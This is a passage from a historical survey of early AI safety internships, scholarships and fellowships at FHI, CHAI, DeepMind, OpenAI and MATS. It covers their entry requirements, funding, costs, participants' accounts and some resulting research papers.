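The other conflict is over the size of the first cohort. Both rosehadshar and Daniel put it at nine people, but the Future of Humanity Institute announced in 2020 that ten scholars were leaving that autumn and called them the first to graduate from the programme. FHI did not state in the notice that all ten had started in October 2018. Most likely, one person from the second intake left early, as FHI allowed, though a late addition to the first cohort could also explain the difference. Nine is the safer figure for the first intake and ten for the departures.

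### The technical AI safety internship

The technical AI safety internship at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was closer to what CHAI offered. In its notice for placements from September 2018 onwards, FHI asked interns to spend about twelve weeks in Oxford working on a specific project. The placements were paid, but FHI did not publish the amount. Applicants needed a background in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or a related field. Research experience was desirable but not required.

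The research topics overlapped heavily with CHAI's. FHI's examples included cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and training from human preferences, the method behind the simulated backflip. They also included safe reinforcement learning through human intervention, in which a person watches a learning agent and blocks dangerous actions. Earlier interns had built a software library for inverse reinforcement learning, studied agents that learn from a human teacher, and worked on active learning, where the system chooses which information to request.

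FHI took applications on a rolling basis and asked only for a CV and a short statement of interest, with no programming test or research proposal. It also asked applicants whether it could pass their materials to partner organisations, and encouraged them to apply to those organisations directly because it had so few places.

The shortage is easy to understand given how few researchers could supervise interns. In a job advertisement that closed on 30 April 2018, the Future of Humanity Institute said that three researchers were working on technical AI safety, in addition to Bostrom. If each had supervised two interns at a time, FHI could have taken six, and the real number may well have been lower. FHI also described its interns in the advertisement as top PhD students in machine learning, a much higher bar than the one in the internship notice. This may have been a boast to attract applicants,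 or it may show whom FHI chose.

No list of these interns or count of applications seems to have survived. FHI's later general list of openings does not include the internship. FHI's visits for work on AI alignment, which it called the AI Alignment Fellowship, may have replaced it.

### Doctoral scholarships

Candidates for FHI's DPhil scholarships first applied to an Oxford department by its January deadline. In the first round, for up to eight students starting in 2019–20, FHI waited until departments had made their offers and then, according to the University of Oxford, invited recommended candidates to complete a separate application. The scholarships therefore helped people who could already win a place at Oxford, but did not address the scarcity of supervisors.

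Live Forever Club's *DPhil Scholarships available at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2019) summarises a later call for scholarships that covered full university fees and provided at least £19,000 a year for living expenses. Students from the UK, the European Union and overseas were eligible. The summary dates from October 2019 and the deadline was 23 February, so FHI evidently held a second round for students starting in 2020.

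When it announced the scheme, the Future of Humanity Institute asked for research that sought to improve humanity's long-term prospects, which leaves room for almost any discipline. Sandberg recalled students of law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology, some of whom were clearly not working on AI. He did not say how many there were, and it is unknown whether FHI filled all eight places in the first year.

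The scholarships came with a desk at FHI and access to the Research Scholars Programme, so a doctoral student could have had the same lunches and seminars as a salaried scholar. The student would also have had a departmental supervisor and worked towards a degree, but the living allowance was well below a senior scholar's salary.

### The summer fellowship

The shortest placement was the summer fellowship, which lasted six weeks according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Summer Research Fellowship*. Each fellow led a project with support from a more experienced researcher on the Research Scholars Programme, and was expected to produce a research article or something similar. Applicants could be anyone from people who had not yet started university to people with doctorates. Their topic had to bear on the long-term future, but not necessarily on AI.

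FHI's list of scholars' achievements shows that the 2019 fellowship in the table was run by the Centre for Effective Altruism and that the 2020 one was FHI's first. Scholars helped to run both, which is presumably why Daniel compared them. The acceptance rate fell from 12% to 9% because applications more than tripled while places nearly tripled, and the change of organiser partly explains the fall.

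According to Live Forever Club's *Future of Humanity Institute launch its 2020 Summer Research Fellowship* (2020), the original call offered six to twelve places in Oxford from 13 July to 21 August, with a stipend, and asked for a proposal of 300 to 500 words. The pandemic then moved the fellowship online, where desks and visas no longer limited the numbers, and FHI took 27 people. With twelve places and the same 300 applicants, the acceptance rate would have been 4%, about as low as for the two-year post. FHI did not open the fellowship for applications in 2021.

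The fellowship also gave research scholars practice in mentoring. At CHAI, PhD students supervised interns who were often only a few years younger, and FHI used its scholars in a similar way. This saved senior researchers time, but it meant that people still learning to choose good projects were advising others on how to choose them.

### The grants

As far as the records show, Open Philanthropy paid for most of this. Its *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* records awards of up to £13,428,434 over three years from July 2018, with part of the money conditional on successful hiring. The largest pieces were for an education and training programme under Cotton-Barratt, biosecurity research, and the institute's programme on the governance of AI. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* confirms that the donation was meant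 to help launch the Research Scholars Programme, but neither account gives the programme's share.

Sandberg wrote that FHI never used a large part of the grant money, because the Faculty of Philosophy had little capacity to handle appointments and then froze hiring. The size of an award is therefore a poor measure of what FHI's scholars received.

Later grants were more specific. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy awarded $939,263 for doctoral places, a figure it updated that October, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*. In May it recommended two grants totalling £1,298,023, then worth $1,586,224, to hire future research scholars, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*. A committee set both amounts by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy published no budget for either.

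The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists two smaller recommended grants for the Research Scholars Programme, $218,000 from the fund itself and $30,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who finances work on existential risk. The fund warned that some of the recommended grants might not be made. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended by far its largest grant for this purpose, $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's early-career programmes.

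The four sets of grants from 2020 and 2021 add up to about $5.9 million. AI Impacts had estimated the whole field's spending on AI safety in 2016 at about $6.6 million. The comparison overstates FHI's spending on AI safety, since much of its money was for people working on other subjects and the hiring freeze was already in force, but it shows that funders were willing to spend much more on training a few years later.

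### What a scholar cost

The May 2020 grant of £1,298,023 came three months before FHI advertised about eight places on the Research Scholars Programme. If the grant was meant to fund exactly those eight people for two years, each would have cost roughly £162,000, or £81,000 a year.

Salaries would have taken less than half of that. FHI offered senior scholars between £32,236 and £36,609 a year in 2019, or roughly £64,000 to £73,000 over a full contract, so eight contracts come to between £516,000 and £586,000. The rest would have had to cover pension contributions, employer's taxes, university overheads, research trips and the staff who ran the programme.

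The grant could instead have been for more than eight people. If pensions and taxes added 30% to a senior salary, and other money paid for staff and offices, each scholar would have cost about £84,000 to £95,000 over the two years, and the grant would have paid for about 14 or 15 scholars. Junior scholars may have earned less, which would raise the number. The two-year cost per scholar was probably between £84,000 and £162,000, with the upper end closer to the programme's full cost.

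The records are only enough to work out a maximum number of doctoral places. At the exchange rate of the May grant, $939,263 was about £769,000. The minimum living allowance for each student was £57,000 over three years or £76,000 over four, so the grant could have supported at most 13 students for three years or ten for four, even with no fees to pay. If it was for eight students, each would have had about £96,000, leaving about £39,000 for fees over three years or £20,000 over four.

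## Safety-team internships at DeepMind and OpenAI in job notices and CVs

AI companies also offered internships, mostly to students partway through a degree, who usually then returned to university. DeepMind's safety researchers had interns by 2018. No surviving record shows an internship on OpenAI's safety team between 2017 and 2020, although OpenAI ran three general schemes for people entering AI research.

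### How DeepMind chose its interns

Richard Everett got an internship at DeepMind in 2017, on his second attempt, and later described the process in an article on DeepMind's website. In his application he named the researchers he most wanted to work with. After a technical interview, he discussed his past work and ideas for projects with them. He had prepared by reviewing his first-year courses in mathematics, statistics and computer science, and by solving coding problems while explaining his steps aloud.

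Everett then became an employee and later ran his team's internships. The team and the intern developed a project together, and the intern took charge of it, usually with advice from several other employees. As an intern, Everett had struggled to settle on one project in the time available. Most CHAI interns did not have this problem because their mentor already had a project in mind.

Everett's team worked on game theory and multi-agent systems, so his account is only indirect evidence about the safety team. The best direct evidence is DeepMind's notice for a post in London, *Research Scientist Intern 2023 (Safety)*. Applicants had to be studying for a PhD in a technical field, be available for 16 to 20 weeks during 2023, and be excited about making AI systems safer. They could start in any month. DeepMind did not list publications or experience of safety research among the requirements,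 and it stated no salary.

The intern's main task was to look for ways present and future AI systems might fail, and to develop remedies. The research could be experimental or theoretical, as long as it fitted the team's wider plans. DeepMind also expected interns to present their findings and to work with groups outside the safety team, so that research on more capable systems would take account of safety.

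For the same annual round, Everett encouraged undergraduates to apply to DeepMind whether or not they had AI experience. The safety internship was open only to PhD students, so the safety team required more of applicants than some other parts of the company did.

No notice for a DeepMind safety internship from 2017 to 2020 seems to have survived. DeepMind may have advertised safety internships separately in those years, or it may have taken general applications and forwarded the ones that named a safety researcher.

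### Known interns with DeepMind's safety researchers

The records show four early placements, held by three people. Gleave, the Berkeley PhD student who mentored many of CHAI's interns, lists two in his CV with dates and supervisors. According to a footnote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), David Krueger did his share of the work as a DeepMind intern. He came from Mila, the Montreal institute that Leike had recommended to newcomers. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) has the same footnote about Siddharth Reddy.

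| Intern | University | Dates | DeepMind researchers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Mila, Montreal | By November 2018 | Jan Leike, Shane Legg and others, as co-authors | Leike and colleagues |
| Siddharth Reddy | Berkeley | By December 2019 | Jan Leike and Shane Legg, as co-authors | Reddy and colleagues |
| Adam Gleave | Berkeley | May to October 2019 | Jan Leike, as supervisor | Gleave |
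| Adam Gleave | Berkeley | January to May 2021 | Geoffrey Irving, as supervisor | Gleave |

The footnotes contain no dates and do not identify Krueger's and Reddy's supervisors. Their internships could have ended well before the papers came out, as Gleave's second did. He left DeepMind in May 2021, and the paper came out in 2022.

The affiliations printed on papers do not reliably distinguish interns from employees. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) presents the work from Gleave's first internship. It lists him under both Berkeley and DeepMind without mentioning an internship, so a reader without his CV could take him for an employee. Its footnote about work done at DeepMind refers to Leike, a former employee who had since moved to OpenAI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI announced that Beth Barnes had gone from its internship to a "position"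 at DeepMind. The table omits her because that term is too vague to show whether she was an intern there.

Leike supervised the intern or wrote a paper with them in three of the four placements. This may be because very few people on the team took interns, or because Leike's papers are the obvious place to look for them. Interns who published nothing would be hard to find this way, so there were probably more than three.

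Supervisors moved between the two companies, so an intern who hoped to work with the same one again could not count on finding them in the same place. Leike had left for OpenAI by the time the paper from Gleave's first internship appeared. Irving, who was at OpenAI in 2018, had joined DeepMind by January 2021.

Gleave's second internship ended in the same month that CHAI welcomed its 2021 interns. His case linked the two kinds of placement, since undergraduates and master's students learned from him while he, as a PhD student, learned from DeepMind's researchers.

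### OpenAI's internships and Fellows programme

OpenAI had interns by the summer of 2017, when Smitha Milli was there, but the most detailed surviving terms are for 2019. That year, OpenAI offered three-month internships with one of its teams, starting in May. It wanted students in the final year of a PhD or an undergraduate degree who could start work within a year of finishing the internship. They also needed strong engineering skills, significant contributions to open-source software and a strong body of scientific work, preferably with first-author papers.

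These requirements were stricter than those DeepMind listed for its safety interns in 2023. Undergraduates could apply in principle, but few have first-author papers. Those who applied by 2 November 2018 would get an answer by 21 December. The later deadlines were mid-February for people without permission to work in the United States and mid-March for everyone else.

The Fellows programme was for people changing field, and OpenAI told anyone in the middle of a degree to apply for an internship instead. Fellows spent two months following a set curriculum and writing a research proposal, then four months carrying it out with a mentor. In the call for September 2018, OpenAI offered up to six places and promised pay at the level of selective software internships in the San Francisco Bay Area, but did not name a sum. The Fellows then at the company had come from genetics, physics, software engineering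 and theoretical computer science. OpenAI admitted another cohort in February 2019 and was recruiting again that July.

FHI's research scholars could also come from another field, but they had two years and could choose to work without a supervisor, whereas a Fellow had to choose a project after two months.

### The OpenAI Scholars

In March 2018, OpenAI announced its Scholars programme for members of groups underrepresented in science and engineering (OpenAI, 2018). Scholars needed permission to work in the United States and had to be comfortable programming in Python, but they did not need machine learning experience. They studied full-time, wrote a weekly blog post and finished with an open-source project. OpenAI let them work from home because many people with families could not move to the Bay Area.

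Each scholar had a mentor, who spent at least an hour a week with them by video call. *Advice on OpenAI Scholars* (2018), by a member of the first class, describes the programme as 13 weeks of intensive self-study "with a touch of guidance". Mentoring a scholar therefore took much less work than supervising an intern.

OpenAI changed the terms almost every year.

| Start of Scholars class | Length | Monthly stipend | Total stipend | Scholars | Applicants |
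|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 3 months | $7,500 | $22,500 | 8 | Over 700 |
| February 2019 | 3 months | $7,500 | $22,500 | 8 | 550 |
| February 2020 | 4 months | $8,500 | $34,000 | 8 planned | Unknown |
| October 2020 | 6 months | $10,000 | $60,000 | 9 finished | Unknown |

The applicant numbers come from OpenAI's introductions of the first class and the second (OpenAI, 2019). They give acceptance rates of about 1.1% and 1.5%, well below the 4% to 6% of FHI's scholars programme. The lower rates do not show that OpenAI's successful applicants were stronger, because OpenAI was inviting people with no background in the subject, while FHI asked for a long research statement, which must have put many people off.

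In 2018 OpenAI selected applicants partly on impact, meaning why the grant and mentoring would help them achieve something they could not achieve otherwise. This was unusual, because most programmes choose the applicants most likely to do well, many of whom would do well anyway. OpenAI dropped the criterion from its list for the 2019 class, which included technical skill, self-motivation and an ability to build a community. For the class of February 2020, it required at least two years of software engineering. Over the three rounds, the programme moved towards people who were already well prepared.

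### How much of OpenAI's training concerned safety

None of OpenAI's three schemes was specifically for AI safety. The 2019 internship notice gives robotics as an example of the work and does not mention a safety team. The Fellows call lists generative models, robotics, training several agents together "and others". Interns and Fellows both worked within research teams, so OpenAI could have placed some of them with its safety researchers, but no document shows that it did.

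One safety researcher, Irving, mentored the scholar Dolapo Martins in 2018. Irving's *Selected papers* include work on training language models from human judgements, but Martins wanted to build machines that learn language as a child does and to help decipher ancient scrolls. A listing that pairs a newcomer with a safety researcher is therefore weak evidence that the newcomer worked on safety.

The project titles suggest a gradual shift towards safety. None of the eight projects on OpenAI's 2019 list is plainly about safety, and their subjects include medical applications, robotics and question answering. Of the seven listed in 2020, one measured how interpretable a game-playing agent's network was, and another concerned small changes to an input that mislead a language model. Both subjects matter to safety, though many people study them for other reasons. OpenAI (2021) was the first to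 name AI safety among its scholars' topics, along with summarisation from human feedback, but it did not say how many of the nine scholars had worked on either topic.

### Companies and university centres compared

Entry requirements are the best-documented point of comparison because the hosts published them. DeepMind wanted PhD students for its 2023 safety internship, and OpenAI wanted interns who had published papers in 2019. CHAI, in its later calls, and FHI, in 2018, asked for a technical background and treated research experience as a bonus. The gap may have been smaller in practice, since CHAI and FHI had both at times looked for PhD students. OpenAI's Scholars programme was easier to qualify for than any internship at CHAI or FHI for applicants who could work in the United States and belonged to one of its target groups.

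The only firm figure for computing resources at the companies is the $25,000 in cloud credits that each OpenAI Scholar received in the first three classes. Open Philanthropy's later two-year grant for CHAI's interns, if spread over 20 interns a year, comes to $12,500 each for stipend, software and computing together. That is half of what OpenAI gave each of its beginners for computing alone, although CHAI's interns may also have had university machines.

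DeepMind's interns presumably had access to much more computing power, though no document gives an amount. Their early projects did not always need it. For example, Reddy and colleagues ran their experiments on handwritten digits, a simple navigation task and a car-racing video game, which a university group could probably have done too.

DeepMind let interns publish at least some of their work. All four known placements led to a public paper, and Reddy and Gleave also released their code, in Gleave's case through CHAI's online account. But two of the four placements are known only from their papers, so the sample favours published work and would miss a project that DeepMind kept secret. OpenAI went further, requiring an open-source project from each of its Scholars. University interns may have had more freedom to publish because universities had no products to protect, but there is no record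 of a refused or delayed publication at either the companies or the universities to test this.

OpenAI designed the Fellows programme with hiring in mind and gave priority to applicants who could join full-time afterwards. Hall (2018), in *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018*, reported that "a number" of the first six Fellows were staying. OpenAI hired all six of the second class. If "a number" means at least two, OpenAI hired at least eight of its first twelve Fellows. This high rate partly reflects the priority rule, since applicants committed to jobs elsewhere were less likely to get in. The 2019 Scholars were guaranteed only an interview.

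Like CHAI, OpenAI soon had former trainees teaching new ones. Karl Cobbe and Johannes Otterbach, Fellows in OpenAI's first class, were mentoring Scholars by 2020, and so was Christine Payne, a 2018 Scholar.

There is no comparable evidence for DeepMind's safety team. Everett's internship led to a job, but on another team, and nobody has published how many safety interns received offers. CHAI could not hire many of its interns because it was a small academic group. The natural next step for them was a PhD, and the university had to admit them for that.

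### Newcomers in 2025 and 2026

The safety teams now recruit more openly. The *DeepMind Student Intern Interest Form* is undated, but it uses the name Google DeepMind, which the company adopted in 2023. It covers London internships in machine learning, safety, security and privacy for bachelor's, master's and PhD students. Students answer questions about a recent project of their own and someone else's project that they enjoyed reading about. The form was meant to measure interest, so it does not prove that any such internship took place.

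OpenAI's safety researchers mentor newcomers through MATS, an outside programme that also appeared in yeedrag's applications. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* tentatively lists 18 prospective mentors from the company, including software engineers and a programme manager. The best-known technical safety groups of 2016 had about a dozen people combined. Most fellows work closely with one or two mentors on a project that fits the mentors' current research, such as monitoring AI agents that write code or training models to resist attack. Applicants must have a genuine interest in safety and be able to carry out a substantial project, but they do not need a PhD. The more conceptual projects do not require experience of machine learning experiments either.

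One person who got into the OpenAI group for autumn 2026 had recently finished an undergraduate degree. Their CV listed research papers in mathematics and automated planning but no machine learning. They took a coding test and a test of research judgement, wrote essays for nine groups of mentors, and presented a paper in a 25-minute interview. The whole application took 35 to 40 hours. The other eight groups turned them down, as did a separate safety fellowship run by OpenAI itself.

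Competition for places has grown quickly. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. With a cohort of about 100, the 4.3% rate implies about 2,300 applicants. A shortage of willing supervisors limited the number of places in the late 2010s, but MATS now rejects most people who offer to supervise, accepting 27% for winter 2026 compared with all of them in summer 2022.

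## What interns and scholars said about the programmes

The fullest first-hand account of what these placements were like is a set of answers that scholars at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wrote in 2020. Interns at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) left shorter ones. The researcher Neel Nanda has described his placements at FHI, CHAI and DeepMind, none of which he much enjoyed.

### What FHI's scholars valued

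On 11 August 2020, while FHI was recruiting the third intake of its Research Scholars Programme, the programme's project manager, rosehadshar, posted scholars' anonymous answers to written prompts about it. About 11 of the 19 scholars had replied. She dropped some prompts that few people had answered or that she thought would not help readers, and she lightly edited some answers. She warned that the sample probably wasn't representative.

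The scholars joined for different reasons. One wanted to sort out career plans, work on their health and find out what kinds of research they were good at. Another had led the research wing of an effective altruism organisation and wanted to do research personally, but had not settled on an area. A third arrived with a fairly specific project and planned to learn the background for it from books and online resources.

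Three of the five published answers about what scholars liked most were about freedom. One scholar said that choosing their own projects meant they were personally committed to every one. Others valued the funding and the university affiliation, which let them pursue whatever opportunities looked best. A scholar who had changed field called the programme the best career decision available at the time. Several mentioned the people they had met, including one who met "a dozen of my favorite people".

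Some of the benefits had little to do with research. Scholars at FHI wrote that the organisers had supported them in taking time to improve their physical and mental health. Asked what they liked most, one said the programme had helped much more with their personal growth and soft skills "than with my career or altruistic impact".

### What they found hard

Four of the six published answers about problems concerned a lack of structure or oversight. Scholars had to organise their own working days, and one had to experiment a little to find a management style that suited them.

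Another scholar complained that talks, seminars and other sessions took up too much of the week and made them less productive, especially in the first year. This is compatible with the previous complaint, because a scholar could have a full calendar and still have nobody to tell them whether their main project was going well.

Some people at FHI felt isolated despite the shared lunches. One philosopher sometimes felt academically alone and wanted more senior people to guide them in their subject. A colleague with a different specialisation sometimes felt the same, and expected this to be common among people who hoped to study a narrow field in depth. Two scholars missed working in a team. One who mostly wrote code and blog posts found that their work had little connection with the rest of the institute.

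One scholar thought FHI gave people few incentives to engage with the outside world. They had given fewer talks and gone to fewer effective altruism conferences there than in two years at a previous employer. The pandemic probably explains part of the drop, since it stopped most events from March 2020. Another scholar noticed that they differed from some of the others in age and research experience. They also took time to get used to how "extremely consequentialist" the programme was, meaning how consistently people judged actions by their results.

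The scholars had reasons to be tactful. They were still on FHI's payroll or had just left it, and the post was meant to attract applicants. According to FHI, at least three of the ten who left the programme that autumn stayed at the institute in other roles. One answer refers to "the person above", so the scholars apparently wrote in a shared document and could read each other's replies. In a group of 19, colleagues could probably guess who had written what.

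Criticism from people in this position deserves more weight than their praise. But FHI had already warned applicants about the lack of structure, so that complaint was safe to make and publish. The remarks about isolation and inwardness are more informative. Nobody criticised a particular adviser or called the research useless, but a scholar who held either view would have been unlikely to write it there.

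The other eight or so scholars did not reply, and it is also unclear what they thought. They may have been too busy or less happy. Five answers were published on whether FHI was a good place for the scholar to be, and all were favourable. If five different people wrote them, they represent about a quarter of the scholars.

### Self-direction after a mathematics thesis

The most detailed answer about problems came from a scholar who had written a master's thesis in mathematics with hardly any supervision. They had expected this to prepare them for FHI, but later decided they had overlooked some important differences.

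For the thesis, a supervisor had indicated which theorem the student should aim for, so the goal was settled. Finding an original idea was hard, but once the student had a proof, they could determine for certain whether it was valid. The student had also spent years in the subject and had a community of peers who helped them assess their work and choose between directions.

At FHI the scholar constantly had to make choices and could use any method from any discipline. They often lacked the experience to tell whether a paper was good, whether they were progressing fast enough, or whether to change their approach.

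Such a scholar might spend two months studying the possible effects of a technology that does not exist yet, and have little to show for it. The question may be unusually hard, the method may be wrong, or two months may be normal for this kind of work. The scholar should change course only if the method is wrong, but has no failed proof to show whether it is. The scholar needs someone who knows the subject well enough to judge the work, which is much the same thing the philosopher was asking for. Better time management would not help much.

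When a reader asked how FHI helped people who were struggling with the freedom, rosehadshar listed conversations with the director, Owen Cotton-Barratt, or with the project managers, support from other scholars, and outside coaching. She also mentioned the programme's regular reviews and supervised projects. FHI was still changing the programme, so it is unclear how much of this the mathematician was offered. Most of it would help a scholar plan and reflect, but only a supervisor or adviser from the right field could judge the quality of the work.

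In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session on the same forum, Cotton-Barratt (2020) agreed that the effective altruism movement had too few people able to mentor researchers. He expected demand for mentoring to stay fairly high for at least a decade. He thought people often learned more from several mentors with different strengths than from one. He also saw large benefits in spending part of a career elsewhere, among leading experts in a field.

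He wanted the programme to produce people who were good at deciding what to do when the options are almost endless. The mathematician had therefore struggled with something close to the skill that FHI hoped to teach. But it is hard to learn to choose good projects without finding out which choices were bad, and in research on the long-term future, finding out can take many years.

### Benefits that might appear later

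David Manheim, who worked with several of the scholars and had visited FHI, replied to the post the next day. He found the answers accurate but thought they missed benefits that only former scholars would see. He predicted that in five years the scholars would say the position had been a prestigious line on their CVs, especially for policy or academic jobs outside effective altruism. They would also value having had paid time to broaden their interests and test whether they enjoyed a kind of work. He expected the network of scholars to become very valuable as the programme grew.

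rosehadshar agreed that much of the value would become clear only afterwards, but called its size quite uncertain, since the first cohort was only just finishing. Manheim's last prediction also assumed that the programme would keep growing, and FHI closed before the five years were up.

During Cotton-Barratt's session, Ben West said he hesitated to recommend the post to life scientists considering a PhD, because he feared that lacking a traditional degree would harm their job prospects. Cotton-Barratt agreed that careers in biosecurity seemed to depend more on credentials. He still thought two years at FHI could make sense after a PhD, or before one if they helped someone choose a better topic.

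Another reader asked Cotton-Barratt to imagine that, ten years on, the programme seemed to have achieved nothing. He answered that the scholars might appear to be doing fairly good things but would, on average, have done more without it. He suggested that ordinary academic pressure might turn out to be surprisingly good for motivation, or that FHI might have fostered a community that was too inward-looking. Both possibilities resemble complaints in the scholars' answers, but he had already commented on rosehadshar's post and had presumably read those answers, so his reply does not independently confirm them.

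FHI was collecting better evidence privately. Its organisers asked scholars in surveys how useful the programme had been and what they would probably have done otherwise, and compared them with some people who had almost joined. Cotton-Barratt had no plans to publish any of this because he worried about privacy with so few scholars, but he liked the idea of releasing summaries once there was more data.

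The comparison with people who nearly joined is the most useful part, because they should resemble the scholars more closely than other applicants do. But some of them may have turned FHI down for something better, which would make the programme look worse than it was. The numbers were also tiny. If 12 of the 19 scholars were doing research five years later, compared with four of ten people who had nearly joined, the gap could easily be due to chance.

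### What CHAI's interns said

The surviving accounts by interns at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) contain no complaints about structure. Fewer would be expected, since the interns usually had a mentor and a defined project, but very few accounts survive. Matthew Rahtz, quoted at the start of CHAI's notice about its 2017 and 2018 interns, said the internship had made him question beliefs he had not known he held, and that he was leaving with "a very different view on what kind of research is valuable". He did not say which research he now valued more or less. CHAI chose the quotation for a notice congratulating its interns, so it is unlikely to be typical.

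Alex Turner, another of these interns, wrote about the internship on his website, under the name TurnTrout. He was finishing a six-year PhD that he had begun in Oregon in 2016. He remembered thinking that he would rather be expelled than miss the 2018 internship. That thought gave him the courage to find a new adviser who would let him work on AI safety, whatever that did to his funding. Wanting to do the internship thus affected his career, apart from anything he learned at Berkeley, though someone willing to risk expulsion might well have found another way into the field.

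Turner also described a conversation in Berkeley in the summer of 2019 with Daniel Filan, one of CHAI's advisers for the 2017 internship. Filan suggested that Turner put together a complete picture of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Turner felt unready and preferred to read more papers first. He kept to familiar problems with clear boundaries, partly because he enjoyed proving theorems, and later considered this a mistake. His experience suggests that clear boundaries, which the mathematician at FHI had struggled without, can make it too easy to avoid the larger question. Turner was about to return to CHAI as a postdoc when he wrote this, so he too had a tie to his former host, although he was writing mainly about his own mistakes.

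Rachum wrote his account for his own mailing list in June 2025, one month into his internship. After three years of working alone, he enjoyed being in an office with other people. He had not joined a team, because he liked to make all the decisions about his research himself. He had spent the month studying why the rate of cooperation among his simulated agents rose and fell, and had presented the work at CHAI's weekly meeting. After only a month, it was too early to judge what the internship would lead to.

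### One intern at three hosts

Hosts' websites rarely publish accounts by rejected applicants or disappointed interns. Richard Everett, who wrote the article for Google DeepMind, had been rejected once but later got a permanent job there. Nanda's account is more useful because he spoke to outside interviewers and criticised all of his internships.

Nanda writes in *About Me* that he did the three placements in the year after he graduated in mathematics from Cambridge in 2020. He worked on mathematical theory at FHI, fairness and robustness at DeepMind, and interpretability at CHAI. Filan said on his podcast, AXRP (2023), that Nanda had done one of the internships with him, presumably the one at CHAI. FHI therefore still took at least one technical intern about two years after the start date in its surviving notice.

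In *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, an interview The Inside View published in 2023, Nanda called all three placements "a bit of a mess for a variety of different reasons" and said that nothing he worked on had really clicked. Two years later, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that he had not much enjoyed any of them. He had not taken to the research areas, and much of the year fell during the pandemic. At the time of both interviews he worked at DeepMind, one of the three hosts he was criticising. He did not say what had gone wrong at each place, so his comments can't be used to rank them.

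Yet spending a lot of time around AI safety researchers that year left him much more convinced that the problem was real and that he could do useful work on it. Before then, he had an offer from the trading firm Jane Street and did not really understand what such researchers did. After the year ended, he joined the AI company Anthropic to work under Chris Olah on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms that neural networks learn, and he came to love that research.

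80,000 Hours tells the same story more cheerfully in its written profile of Nanda. It credits the internships with helping him see himself as an AI safety researcher, but doesn't mention that he hadn't enjoyed them. 80,000 Hours had helped him find the FHI internship, and it offers readers the same free advice at the end of the profile. The profile doesn't contradict the interviews, but someone who read only the profile would think the internships had gone well.

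Nanda's account is the clearest case of an intern who disliked the work and still found the placements useful. He might have rated any of the three as a failure in a satisfaction survey at the end. But he had been reading about AI safety since he was about 14 and was meeting researchers through 80,000 Hours during the same period, so even he could not easily say how much the internships influenced his decision.

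## What interns published

Five papers from 2016 to 2021 show what a placement could lead to. Three came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and one each from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and DeepMind. Four are about reward functions, and the fifth is a search for structure inside neural networks. It is unclear which of OpenAI's safety papers from these years, if any, had an intern or Fellow as an author.

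### Paying to see the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward after every action. This is a lot of work if a person has to supply each reward. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, studied an agent that loses a fixed amount from its total each time it chooses to see its reward. Rewards it doesn't look at still count towards the total, but it learns nothing from them.

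*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial of two cheap treatments, where doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each additional patient. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments is tiny, and the researchers must decide whether another evaluation is worth the money.

In the simplest version, the agent chooses repeatedly among several options whose average rewards it does not know. It tries to minimise its expected regret, meaning what it loses compared with always choosing the best option and never paying to look:

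Regret = E[ Σ (μ* − Rₜ + cQₜ) ]

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and c is the cost of looking. Qₜ is 1 if the agent looks in that round and 0 otherwise.

In the worst case, regret grows with the number of rounds n as n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when looking carries no penalty. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, regret is about 464 compared with 100. The agent needs many looks to tell two nearly equal options apart, and each look carries the full penalty even though choosing the wrong option would lose little reward.

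The best strategy is to look for a while and then stop for good, because an agent that skips a look learns nothing and has less time left to use what a later look would reveal. Calculating exactly when to stop takes far too long in practice, so Krueger and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb. The agent estimates how many looks it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best. It keeps looking only if the total penalty for those looks is less than an adjustable constant times the expected loss from committing now.

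For example, suppose the constant is 1, the agent would need 30 looks, and each look reduces its reward by 2. The agent should continue if the expected loss from committing now is 100 over the remaining rounds, but stop if that loss has fallen to 40.

In tests over 10,000 rounds, the rule never quite beat the alternatives, but it was less sensitive to changes in cost. Krueger and colleagues also tested other methods on tasks with several states, where the agent should avoid paying for rewards it will receive whatever it does. No method was best on every task, and they warned readers not to treat the experiments as a rigorous evaluation.

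David Krueger, the first of the paper's four authors, gave a Montreal affiliation. He was probably an intern at the Future of Humanity Institute, since Evans lists him among the people he mentored in 2016 and the institute mentioned past interns who had worked on active learning for reinforcement learning. Jan Leike, later Krueger's co-author at DeepMind, was another author.

Sebastian Schulze, a PhD student at Oxford, developed a stronger method with Owain Evans. Their agent simulates possible futures, including how it would use what it learned each time it checked its reward. On 25 small random problems it earned 60.2 on average, compared with 55.7 for a simpler agent that checked its reward the first few times it tried each action, and 48.5 for one using a version of Krueger's rule. But on the largest problem they designed, the simpler agent scored higher, earning 42.9 to their agent's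 32.9. Evans lists no later paper with active reinforcement learning in its title, and by 2025 he was studying deception and other unwanted behaviour in language models.

### The unbroken vase

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) looked for information about people's preferences that takes them no effort to provide. In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its way. A robot that maximises only the reward she specified will break the vase. But Alice has been using the room for some time and the vase is still intact, and she would probably have broken it by now if she did not care about it.

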